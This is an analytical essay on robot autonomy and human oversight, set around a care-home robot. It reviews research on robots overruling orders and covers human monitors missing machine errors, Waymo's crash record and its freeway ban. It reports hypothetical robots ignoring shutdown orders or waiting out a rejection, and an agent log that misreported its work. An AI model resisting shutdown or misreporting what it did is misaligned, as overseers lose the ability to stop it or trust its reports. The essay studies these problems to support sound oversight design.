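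They call the probability that the robot does what she ordered its obedience. Its autonomy advantage is the extra value it achieves, on average, compared with following the order:

$$\Delta = E[\,R(\text{action the robot chose}) - R(\text{action the person ordered})\,]$$

Here R is the value of an action to the person. When the robot obeys, the two actions are the same and the difference is zero, so a positive advantage can come only from disobedience. Suppose the carer orders the best setting on 80 days out of 100, and each of her 20 mistakes lowers the value to the resident by 5 points. A robot that recognised and corrected every mistake would have an average advantage of 1 point a day and an obedience of 80%. A robot that always obeyed would carry out all 20 mistaken orders.

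Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that makes the best use of a person's orders will obey every order only if she is perfectly rational. If she never makes mistakes, each order must be the best action under her true weights. The robot can therefore discard any set of weights under which one of her orders would be a mistake, and her latest order is the best action under every set that remains. But if she can make mistakes, an order is only evidence of what she values, and many earlier orders may outweigh it. As orders accumulate, the share that the robot obeys falls towards the share that are best. The robot can eventually gain more by departing from the orders of a person who makes more mistakes, but the gain takes longer because her orders are poorer evidence.

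This is the strongest mathematical support for letting robots overrule people, but it assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct.

### What the robot's model leaves out

Milli and colleagues tested that assumption in simulations with 10 actions and 10 features. The robot used maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that made the person's orders so far most probable. With the right features, it did better than a blindly obedient robot and approached the largest possible advantage. When the researchers removed features that the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than blind obedience. When they added irrelevant features, it obeyed more than it would have with the correct model but still eventually reached the largest possible advantage.

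Suppose the resident gets migraines, and on those days the carer orders the curtains closed. The robot's model includes brightness and warmth but not headaches, so the robot takes the order for a mistake by someone who usually wants light. It opens the curtains and the resident suffers. Including an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of her cardigan, does much less harm. The robot needs more orders to learn that the colour doesn't matter, but until then it can explain more of the carer's orders, so it obeys more of them.

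Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few, but this helps only with features somebody has thought of. A policy trained on camera images may have no list of features to extend, and it can still lack information it needs, such as a headache that may not be visible in the images.

They also propose a test of whether the robot's features are complete. The robot obeys its first ten orders. It then finds the weights that best explain each order on its own and checks whether it would have chosen the same action under those weights. If its features are complete, it nearly always would have, because there are usually weights that make the ordered action the best one. Suppose brightness is its only feature. The best curtain setting is then either fully open or fully closed, depending on the weight. If the carer orders the curtains half closed,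 no weight on brightness can explain the order, so she must either have made a mistake or care about something else, perhaps glare on the television.

If the share of orders the robot can explain this way falls below a cut-off close to 100%, it obeys every order from then on. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimates. In the simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

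A robot can pass the test and still be wrong. If the resident has no migraine during the first ten orders, the test does not cover migraines. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that cannot tell a better action from a worse one and always performs the worse one when it acts for itself. Such a robot might treat plain water as the same drink as thickened water, which is safer for some people with trouble swallowing. Each time the carer ordered thickened water, the robot would count its prediction as correct, and after the tenth order it would start bringing plain water.

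Carey's main example is a robot with a sign error in its program. In one case, the robot counts a 50-point loss for the person as a 54-point gain. Its program does not allow for an error in this part, so the robot ignores an order to shut down, however well it has learned from earlier orders. If the program has a 10% chance of containing the error, and the error does damage in half of those cases, the person's expected result is negative whatever orders she gives. A stop command that the robot cannot overrule makes her expected result positive again, unless the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify. In the care home, this means the signal from the stop button should bypass the learned policy.

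### Robots and people who each know only part

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows, but a carer at the nurses' station can't see the table. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the person lacks information the robot has, the robot may do better by not asking, even if the person reasons perfectly.

Their example is a program that helps someone delete files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The program's code works on only one of them, and only the program can detect which. All four combinations are equally likely. Matching code scores 3 points on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly and loses 1 point, but new code on the old system crashes the computer and loses 5. If the program always asks, a user with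 the old system has to refuse because she can't tell whether the code is safe, and the average score is 1. If the program runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75.

Garber and colleagues prove that when either the robot or the person knows everything the other knows, the better-informed one can safely make the whole decision. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information, or the robot less, can surprisingly make the best robot ask less often. But if the robot can pass on everything it has observed, the person can always decide, so a robot that asks about the newspapers should at least send a photograph of them.

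The robot may also misunderstand the reply. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an AI assistant that is 90% sure its owner will like a hotel. Asking first raises the value of the booking only from 40 points to 40.5, so the assistant should stop asking if it mishears more than about one answer in 80. Neth adds that a machine may not value information at all. If its decision rule gives extra weight to the worst case, it may choose not to ask because the answer could mislead it.

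### Corrections that come too late

Even a robot that has the right features and perceives a correction perfectly can fail to act on it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a game in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and two more will complete either a wide shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, with one at the side and one on top. The person wants the wide shape and puts her block at the side. That is the only correct move for the wide shape but one of two equally good moves for the tall one, so it doubles the odds that she wants the wide shape. If the robot was more than two-thirds sure of the tall shape beforehand, it still considers that shape more likely and puts the last block on top, and she could have done nothing to prevent this.

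Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that treats her moves as signals. Someone who wanted the tall shape would have put her block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean she wants the wide shape. This works when each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. A carer who moves a chair while talking to a resident may not be signalling anything.

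Longer tasks create other problems. Freedman and Gleave consider a game of 100 rounds in which the person rejects the robot's opening proposal and tells it to switch off. The robot's best strategy is to stay on, do nothing for the rest of the round and then propose something else, because it may still be useful in the other 99. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "switch off" removes this reason to ignore her. People also find long plans harder to judge than single actions, but breaking the plans into short steps means asking more questions.

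Preferences can also change during the task. Milli and colleagues assume that the person's weights stay the same. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to differ from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before the game starts. It also includes a proof that learning to help has fundamental limits when preferences adapt during the game. A resident who comes to like a dim room because the robot keeps closing her curtains might be an example of such adaptation.

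A robot that overrules people for their own safety may also keep avoiding harm without ever achieving what they wanted, which Hornig (2026) calls a "safety trap" in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*. For example, a robot that refused to put water on any cluttered table would never spill it on a newspaper, but the resident would not get the water.

### More than one robot, and more than one person

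Robots that would each defer to a person when working alone may not defer when working together. Agrawal and colleagues study two robots that have the same goal but may hold different beliefs about what each action is worth. If the value of both robots acting is the sum of their separate values, robots that would each wait for approval when working alone will also wait as a pair. When the values combine in other ways, one robot may do better by acting immediately, given what it expects the other to do. A home that tested each of its robots separately could miss this problem.

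A deeper problem arises when the robot ​serves several people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave a second human to future work, but a care home has many. Suppose a resident wants to keep her newspapers, a nurse wants them gone because people slip on them, and a daughter wants the cuttings for a scrapbook. If the nurse tells the robot to throw them away, her order is correct by her own standards but a serious mistake by the resident's. The error rate e therefore has no definite value until somebody decides whose preferences count. Even if only the resident's count, the nurse has to guess them, whereas the person in the off-switch game knows her own.

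The robot may not share the goal of anyone in the home either. Its manufacturer might have trained it to clear as many tables as possible, with a penalty for each question because customers dislike interruptions. It could weigh its options correctly by that measure and still throw out the cuttings. It might also not weigh options at all. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current AI models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. The games can help designers work out when a robot should ask, but they give no assurance that a robot trained on data will do so.

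A robot with exactly the right goal could still treat the resident badly. Wängberg and colleagues observe that a robot may serve a person's interests and still refuse to let her decide, if it considers her too irrational to know what is good for her. Such a refusal is sensible when the person is a toddler in a car. But suppose the resident has mild dementia and is wrong about half the time when asked whether she has finished with a newspaper. By the calculation above, even a robot that was only 70% sure should throw the papers away without asking her. But the newspapers are hers, and her right to keep them doesn't depend on how often she answers correctly. The home should therefore put residents' belongings outside the boundary of the robot's autonomy, and let the robot weigh whether asking is worthwhile only where nobody has a prior right to decide.

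## Do people who oversee robots catch their mistakes?

Having a robot ask a carer about a pile of newspapers is useless if she approves whatever it proposes. Accident reports and experiments suggest that overseers miss many mistakes, often while feeling sure that they have checked properly, but that they catch many more in some conditions than in others.

### What an overseer needs

Liu and Xu argue that people control a machine only if they understand how it makes decisions and have enough time to make an informed choice and step in effectively. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that human intervention offers little protection when operators lack information, time or authority. On the water round, a carer would need to know what the robot reads and what the nurse has ordered, and would need the authority and time to stop the robot before the resident drinks.

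Automation tends to weaken all of these. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarise the central irony as follows. The more a system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on, so they are least prepared when they are most needed. The "automation conundrum" that Schraagen cites is a later version of this idea by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley.

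People who only watch take in less than people who do the work, so they can miss information in plain view. They also often don't use their authority over a system because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues write that people agree with a machine more readily if they see its answer before forming their own, and that people who approve one request after another stop reading them closely. A carer who is free to refuse a robot's requests may therefore still rarely do so.

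### The operator in Tempe

The operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 met most of these requirements. The US National Transportation Safety Board described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The operator had completed a three-week training course and had travelled the route 73 times in automated mode. She could steer or brake at any time. Streetlights lit the road, nothing blocked her view, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. But her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, including about five of the last six seconds.

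The car depended on its operator. Its software detected something 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying it as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each change erased the object's earlier positions. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. It then held back hard braking for one second, partly to let the operator take control. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off in automated mode. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

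The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also called such distraction a typical effect of working with automation and criticised Uber for doing too little about it. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two operators to one. Cameras filmed the operators, and although supervisors rarely checked the recordings, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones in less than a year. This suggests that the problem went well beyond one operator.

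One crash can't show how often human monitors fail. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and other operators reported meeting pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, presumably without a crash. However, the NTSB found that research consistently shows people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and detect fewer of them when failures are rare. A carer watching the robot in the corridor with her thumb on a stop button will probably watch less closely after a year without an accident.

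Uber later put the second operator back, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, which works whether or not anyone is looking. The NTSB thought the changes to supervision began to address the problem, though it had no figures on how many more hazards the operators then caught.

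### When a person improves the result

Overseers who pay attention may still make a machine's decisions worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences in standard deviations to compare tests with different scoring. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

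The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI judged better. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study in which the AI was equally accurate on two tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
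| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

In the hotel review task, people changed four more answers in every hundred from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In the bird task, people working with the AI made about half as many mistakes as people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

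For the care home, this counts against having a carer approve bath temperatures that the robot chooses better than she does, but favours having a nurse approve drinks, because she knows about swallowing problems that aren't in the robot's schedule. The experiments can't settle either case, because they mostly measure average performance, in which a missed choking risk might count no more than a lukewarm bath, and they may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. The home also has to find out first whether the person or the robot is the better judge.

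Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same 74 papers and offers a possible reason. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. Explanations were associated with gains when people got this feedback and with losses when they didn't. The studies also differed in other ways, so the feedback may not have caused the improvement. Still, a carer who approves a glass of water and never hears whether the resident coughed has little chance of learning which requests to doubt.

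### Checking without finding the mistake

In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the AI usually gave advice and a person decided. A robot's overseer more often has to judge work that the machine has already planned or done. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of oversight with 36 people who used an AI agent to write short computer programs. Some programs contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal, such as adding up a customer's charges but ignoring refunds. The instructions warned participants that passing the tests didn't prove a program correct.

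Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 65 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but many of them reran the example provided or asked the agent to check itself, which gave them no information about refunds. In 35 cases their checks produced evidence of the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence without recognising it. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants still rated their confidence that the program met its requirements at four or five out of five.

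Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, although these groups had only seven and six members. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference, so programming skill seems to matter more than experience with the agents. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. After they saw the results of their first three programs, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted in the second round, though not more frequent.

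Participants also seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a program that had openly failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but it fits the NTSB's view that reliable machines make people less watchful.

A better display may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people who reviewed the work of an agent that uses a web browser. In an early trial, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart, and one participant believed it even though the website showed only two. The researchers designed a new display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Twelve participants found errors faster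 with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. A care home could easily make the same mistake by giving staff a screen that reads "water delivered" when they need to check the glass.

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents on three experiments and caught only 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents working under a lead agent. But these catches were useful because the person asked whether the measurements made physical sense, while the agents mostly searched code and logs. For example, the person noticed that the measuring positions still fell on a 0.05-millimetre grid although the settings allowed steps of 0.01 millimetres, and an agent then corrected the program. The people who exposed the false missile alarm of 1980 had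 a similar advantage because they could consult other warning systems.

Most of this evidence concerns software, and the checking was often artificial. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for relying largely on conceptual arguments and controlled studies of made-up checking tasks. Real carers might try harder than the programmers, one of whom admitted making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. But carers would have far less than ten minutes for each check.

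### One person and forty robots

Designers of drone fleets estimate how many machines one person can handle with a ratio called the fan-out. *FleetScape* (2026) defines it as the average time between one machine's requests for attention divided by the average time needed to deal with each. A company that runs robots in several care homes might have one person answer requests from 40 of them. If each robot asks twice an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds, the fan-out is

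$$\frac{1800 \text{ seconds}}{30 \text{ seconds}} = 60 \text{ robots}$$

Forty robots make 80 requests an hour, which take 30 seconds each to answer, so the person is busy 67% of the time. If requests arrive at random, a robot waits about 30 seconds on average before the person gets to it, which is fine for a question about newspapers. However, the 30 seconds allowed for each answer must include the time it takes to understand what is happening. In *FleetScape*'s pilot studies, people needed about 38 seconds to take manual control of a drone, including five seconds to understand the situation.

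Then a storm cuts the power, the corridors go dark, and every robot starts sending requests three times as often. Answering 240 requests an hour would take the person two hours. If each robot stands still and sends no new requests until it gets an answer, the queue eventually stops growing. By then, about 20 of the 40 robots are waiting at any moment, each for nearly ten minutes per request. After the lights come back on, the queue takes about another 20 minutes to clear. The person could keep up only by answering each request in 15 seconds, which would halve the time for checking just when the robots are less certain what to do.

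A low average workload can hide moments when several robots need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often people had to help a single robot arm learn four tasks and estimated that ten such arms would keep one operator busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time. It warns that these figures set no upper limit on how many robots may ask for help at once or how long they may wait. According to *GURU* (2026), field studies for the American military research agency DARPA showed that one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but that the person's workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload.

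Waymo's driverless taxis faced something very like the storm on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a later hearing that the cars had handled the early stages of the outage, and that requests built up as it went on into the evening.

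The surge also tied up Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The cars also got in each other's way. In a post for Stanford CIS, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers treat each car as a separate case.

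Waymo's account supports the reasoning in the staffing example but doesn't include enough data to confirm its numbers. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per worker. To work out how busy those workers are, outsiders would also need to know how often the cars request help and how long each response takes. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated the industry's use of remote workers and complained of "a stunning lack of transparency".

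The engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalled cars pointed to a failure of operational management, not software. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. It has since begun giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that Waymo's product manager told the hearing the company could bring in more remote workers as demand rose, but that city supervisors were sceptical. Extra workers help only if they can start before the queue forms. Reducing the number of requests helps immediately, but somebody has to establish before the next power cut that the cars' own judgement is good enough.

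### Approving, watching or auditing

Approving each action is worthwhile when the person knows something the robot doesn't and has time to use it. A nurse meets both conditions if she decides before the round which residents may drink. To guard against her simply agreeing with the robot, the home could ask her "may this resident drink?" before showing her the robot's proposal. Approval does little good when the robot is the better judge or when requests come too fast to read.

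Watching a reliable robot for rare failures is the form of oversight with the least support. It can work when failures are obvious and leave time to respond, as when a robot drops a towel and someone picks it up. Short shifts and a second watcher may help. But a home shouldn't count on a carer with a stop button to prevent a collision that happens in two seconds.

That leaves setting limits beforehand and auditing afterwards. Limits don't depend on anyone's attention at the critical moment, and the simulations of Volvo's brakes show how much this can matter. But there is little direct evidence. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled fixed in advance which parts of a task the person and the AI would each do. In those three, the person and the AI together did slightly better than either did alone, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

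An auditor has more time than a carer in the middle of her round, but she faces the same difficulty as the programmers, who were also reviewing finished work. If a robot makes 1,000 deliveries a week and gets one in 100 wrong, an auditor who reviews 50 at random has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one error. If she recognises only 40% of the errors she sees, roughly the programmers' rate, her chance of finding one falls to 18%. The residents have already had ten wrong deliveries by then, so audits suit mistakes that the home can put right. They work better if the auditor compares the robot's log with an independent source, such as the nursing notes or what the residents remember.

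The home can also plant mistakes, as the researchers did, to measure how well its staff catch them. Once a month it could send carers a few false requests that they should refuse, such as water for a resident who is not allowed to drink, with no glass on the trolley. If the carers approve most of these requests, the home should stop treating their approval as a safeguard.

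## Where do robots decide better than people?

A carer's approval is most useful where she is the better judge, so the care home needs a fair way to compare her with the robot. Suppose the robot gives 1,000 baths and scalds two residents, while carers give another 1,000 and scald six. The robot's scald rate is a third of the carers', but that may be because the home gave it the residents who can test the water themselves and left the frailest to the carers. The counts may also measure different things, if the robot logs every patch of red skin and carers report only blisters.

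Eight scalds, six caused by carers and two by the robot, are too few to show which is safer. If the two were equally safe, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven nearly 30% of the time. And if an exhausted agency worker caused three of the carers' six scalds, the home has to decide whether to compare the robot with its carers as they are or with a rested, attentive carer.

A fair comparison between robots and people needs the same conditions, the same definition of harm, enough exposure for rare harms to show up, and a stated human baseline. Driving comes closest to meeting them. Police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report their automated cars' crashes since 2021.

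### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, most of them in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, regardless of who was at fault. The counts below are approximate.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction |
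|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Anybody injured | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varies with the type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Waymo bases the human figures on police reports from the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes nationwide go unreported to the police. That estimate may not fit every city, but without the correction Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only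 crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

Three serious crashes are too few to estimate the reduction precisely. If the human figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 99%, and even 85% would be a large improvement. Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately.

### What outside researchers make of it

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, did its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Companies have had to report scrapes that most drivers would ignore, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 crashes and excluded the 78% they judged too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28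 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (confidence interval 60% to 75%).

The two studies use very different human baselines. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Waymo's figure includes an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense streets where its taxis work. The IIHS figure counts only crashes in police records and covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by Waymo's method and 76% fewer by the IIHS method, but these percentages don't show that one baseline is about five times the other.

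More miles of driving data can also settle questions that a smaller study leaves open. Teoh and colleagues found three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate slightly above that of human drivers, but the true rate could have been anywhere from a third of the human rate to more than three times as high. Waymo's larger record has nine crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

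Empty cars complicate the comparison. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect on severity in crashes from several companies. Somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and in 66% of human drivers' crashes. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell as much as injury crashes did. This is a good reply, because empty seats don't explain why Waymo's cars have so many fewer violent crashes.

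The crash reports are weaker evidence because the companies write them. Jang had a language model read the companies' descriptions and identify which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model recognised only seven of these from the descriptions. Human readers may do better, but they depend on the same descriptions.

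Teoh and colleagues also warn that crashing at a lower rate than people do doesn't make a car "safe". Their baseline includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it measures how people drive on average, not how well they can drive. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can't calculate those drivers' crash rate for comparison. Other robotaxi companies don't publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate their cars' crash rates. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that Waymo's cars crash much less than average drivers do on ordinary streets in a handful of mostly warm cities.

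### Barred from California's freeways

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, and its published comparison doesn't cover them. The following spring its cars started driving into roadworks, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April one car in Phoenix passed signs closing a ramp and entered a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

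Waymo found that its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. It stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars. It designed new software to recognise the zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote workers to help a car that had entered a zone. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all of them had the new software by 29 June. According to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, none of the spring incidents caused a collision or an injury.

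On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, effective 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the new incidents came after earlier restrictions and fixes (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

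Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets, although the DMV has no authority there. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the areas that had these trips. Waymo's taxis still run on ordinary streets, and the company continues to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

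To get its permission back, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). By 18 November the DMV had given no date for a decision.

### A good average and a recurring failure

Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers overall but dangerous at roadworks, because a rare situation hardly affects an average. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs through a lane closed for roadworks, where a car is 50 times as likely to crash as a human driver, and that the car has 80% fewer crashes everywhere else. If human drivers face the same risk on every mile, the car still has 79.5% fewer crashes overall. The half-point difference would be too small to notice in the published figures, but people working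 in the closed lane would be in serious danger.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, wants people to judge these cars by consistent data from millions of miles and not overreact to a viral video or an isolated incident, according to Smart Cities Dive. That is sensible advice about the single incident on Interstate 280, but it fits the construction zones less well. Waymo's cars entered them at least 16 times in 2026, 15 of those on just three days. The cars run the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next can easily do the same, whereas a drowsy driver who misses the cones doesn't make other drivers more likely to miss them. The failure also recurred after Waymo had tried to fix it, which is good evidence that it would happen again.

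The lack of injuries is only mildly reassuring. If each entry carried the same independent risk of a collision, 16 entries without one would be compatible with a risk of up to about one in six per entry. The real risk may be far lower, but 16 entries are too few to show that.

Good average performance is a reason to let the cars carry passengers, but if they keep failing in conditions that can be identified beforehand, that is a reason to keep them out of those conditions. California's order takes this approach by closing freeways to Waymo and leaving ordinary streets open. A ban covering only freeways with roadworks would inconvenience passengers less. But Waymo had already changed its operations to avoid planned closures, and its cars still entered one, so the wider ban is reasonable until the company shows that a fix works.

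The ban may also reduce safety. Some passengers will now travel on freeways with human drivers, and nobody knows whether that is more dangerous, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. Crash records also don't show how often human drivers enter closed lanes, since most of these entries presumably don't cause a crash.

By the same reasoning, a care home whose robot skids on wet floors could keep it out of any corridor that someone is mopping. If the robot can't reliably tell which corridors those are, the home could keep it out of all corridors during cleaning hours.

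### Surgery on pig organs

Evidence on surgery is at a much earlier stage. Surgical robots in hospitals mostly reproduce a surgeon's hand movements. In *SRT-H* (2025), Ji Woong Kim and colleagues, many of them at Johns Hopkins University, described a robot that carried out part of a gallbladder removal by itself. It learned from recordings of surgeons working on pig tissue. One part of its policy uses camera images to produce a short instruction in words, such as to place the next clip, and another part turns the instruction into movements. If a movement goes slightly wrong, the first part can issue a correction, such as to move the arm left and try again.

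In tests on eight gallbladders from dead pigs, a surgical robot found the duct and the artery, closed them with clips and cut them, a sequence of 17 tasks. It succeeded on all eight without human help, though more slowly than a surgeon. It made mistakes and recovered from them, which may matter more for real operations than a perfect first attempt would.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the robot decides better than a surgeon. Eight successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. To be 95% confident that serious errors occur in fewer than three operations in 1,000, researchers would need about 1,000 operations without a serious error. The conditions were also easier than in a living patient, because a dead pig's organ doesn't bleed or move with each breath. A surgeon must be sure which duct is which before cutting, and inflammation or unusual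 anatomy can make that hard.

The researchers also judged harm by counting completed steps, whereas a patient cares about how she is a month later. An earlier robot from Johns Hopkins stitched the intestines of live pigs in 2022, but it relied on markers attached to the tissue and on a more rigid plan. Learning from recordings removes some of that rigidity. The next useful evidence would come from a test on live animals in which surgeons do the same steps under the same conditions and someone other than the developers judges the results.

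### One mistake in a hundred

The care-home robot belongs to a third group, general-purpose robots that do many chores in places built for people. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) opens with a care home in 2036 where humanoids carry coffee, make beds and bring water for pills. The paper describes today's versatile robots as still "glitchy", with hands far less dexterous than human ones. Forecasters nevertheless expect manufacturers to ship about 82,000 humanoids in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024.

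Rachman and colleagues explain why a high success rate may not be enough. A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time is a technical feat, but if it makes 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes. It would need to be right 99.99% of the time to make one mistake a day, and about 99.9997% of the time to make one a month.

Mistakes can also add up within a task. If bringing a glass of water takes 50 movements and all of them must go right, a robot that is 99% reliable on each movement succeeds only about 60% of the time. The robots that learned from their fleet's logs already succeed 97.3% of the time. At 50 movements a task, this would mean that only about one movement in 1,800 caused a failure. Still, 10,000 movements a day would amount to 200 tasks, and five or six of them would fail.

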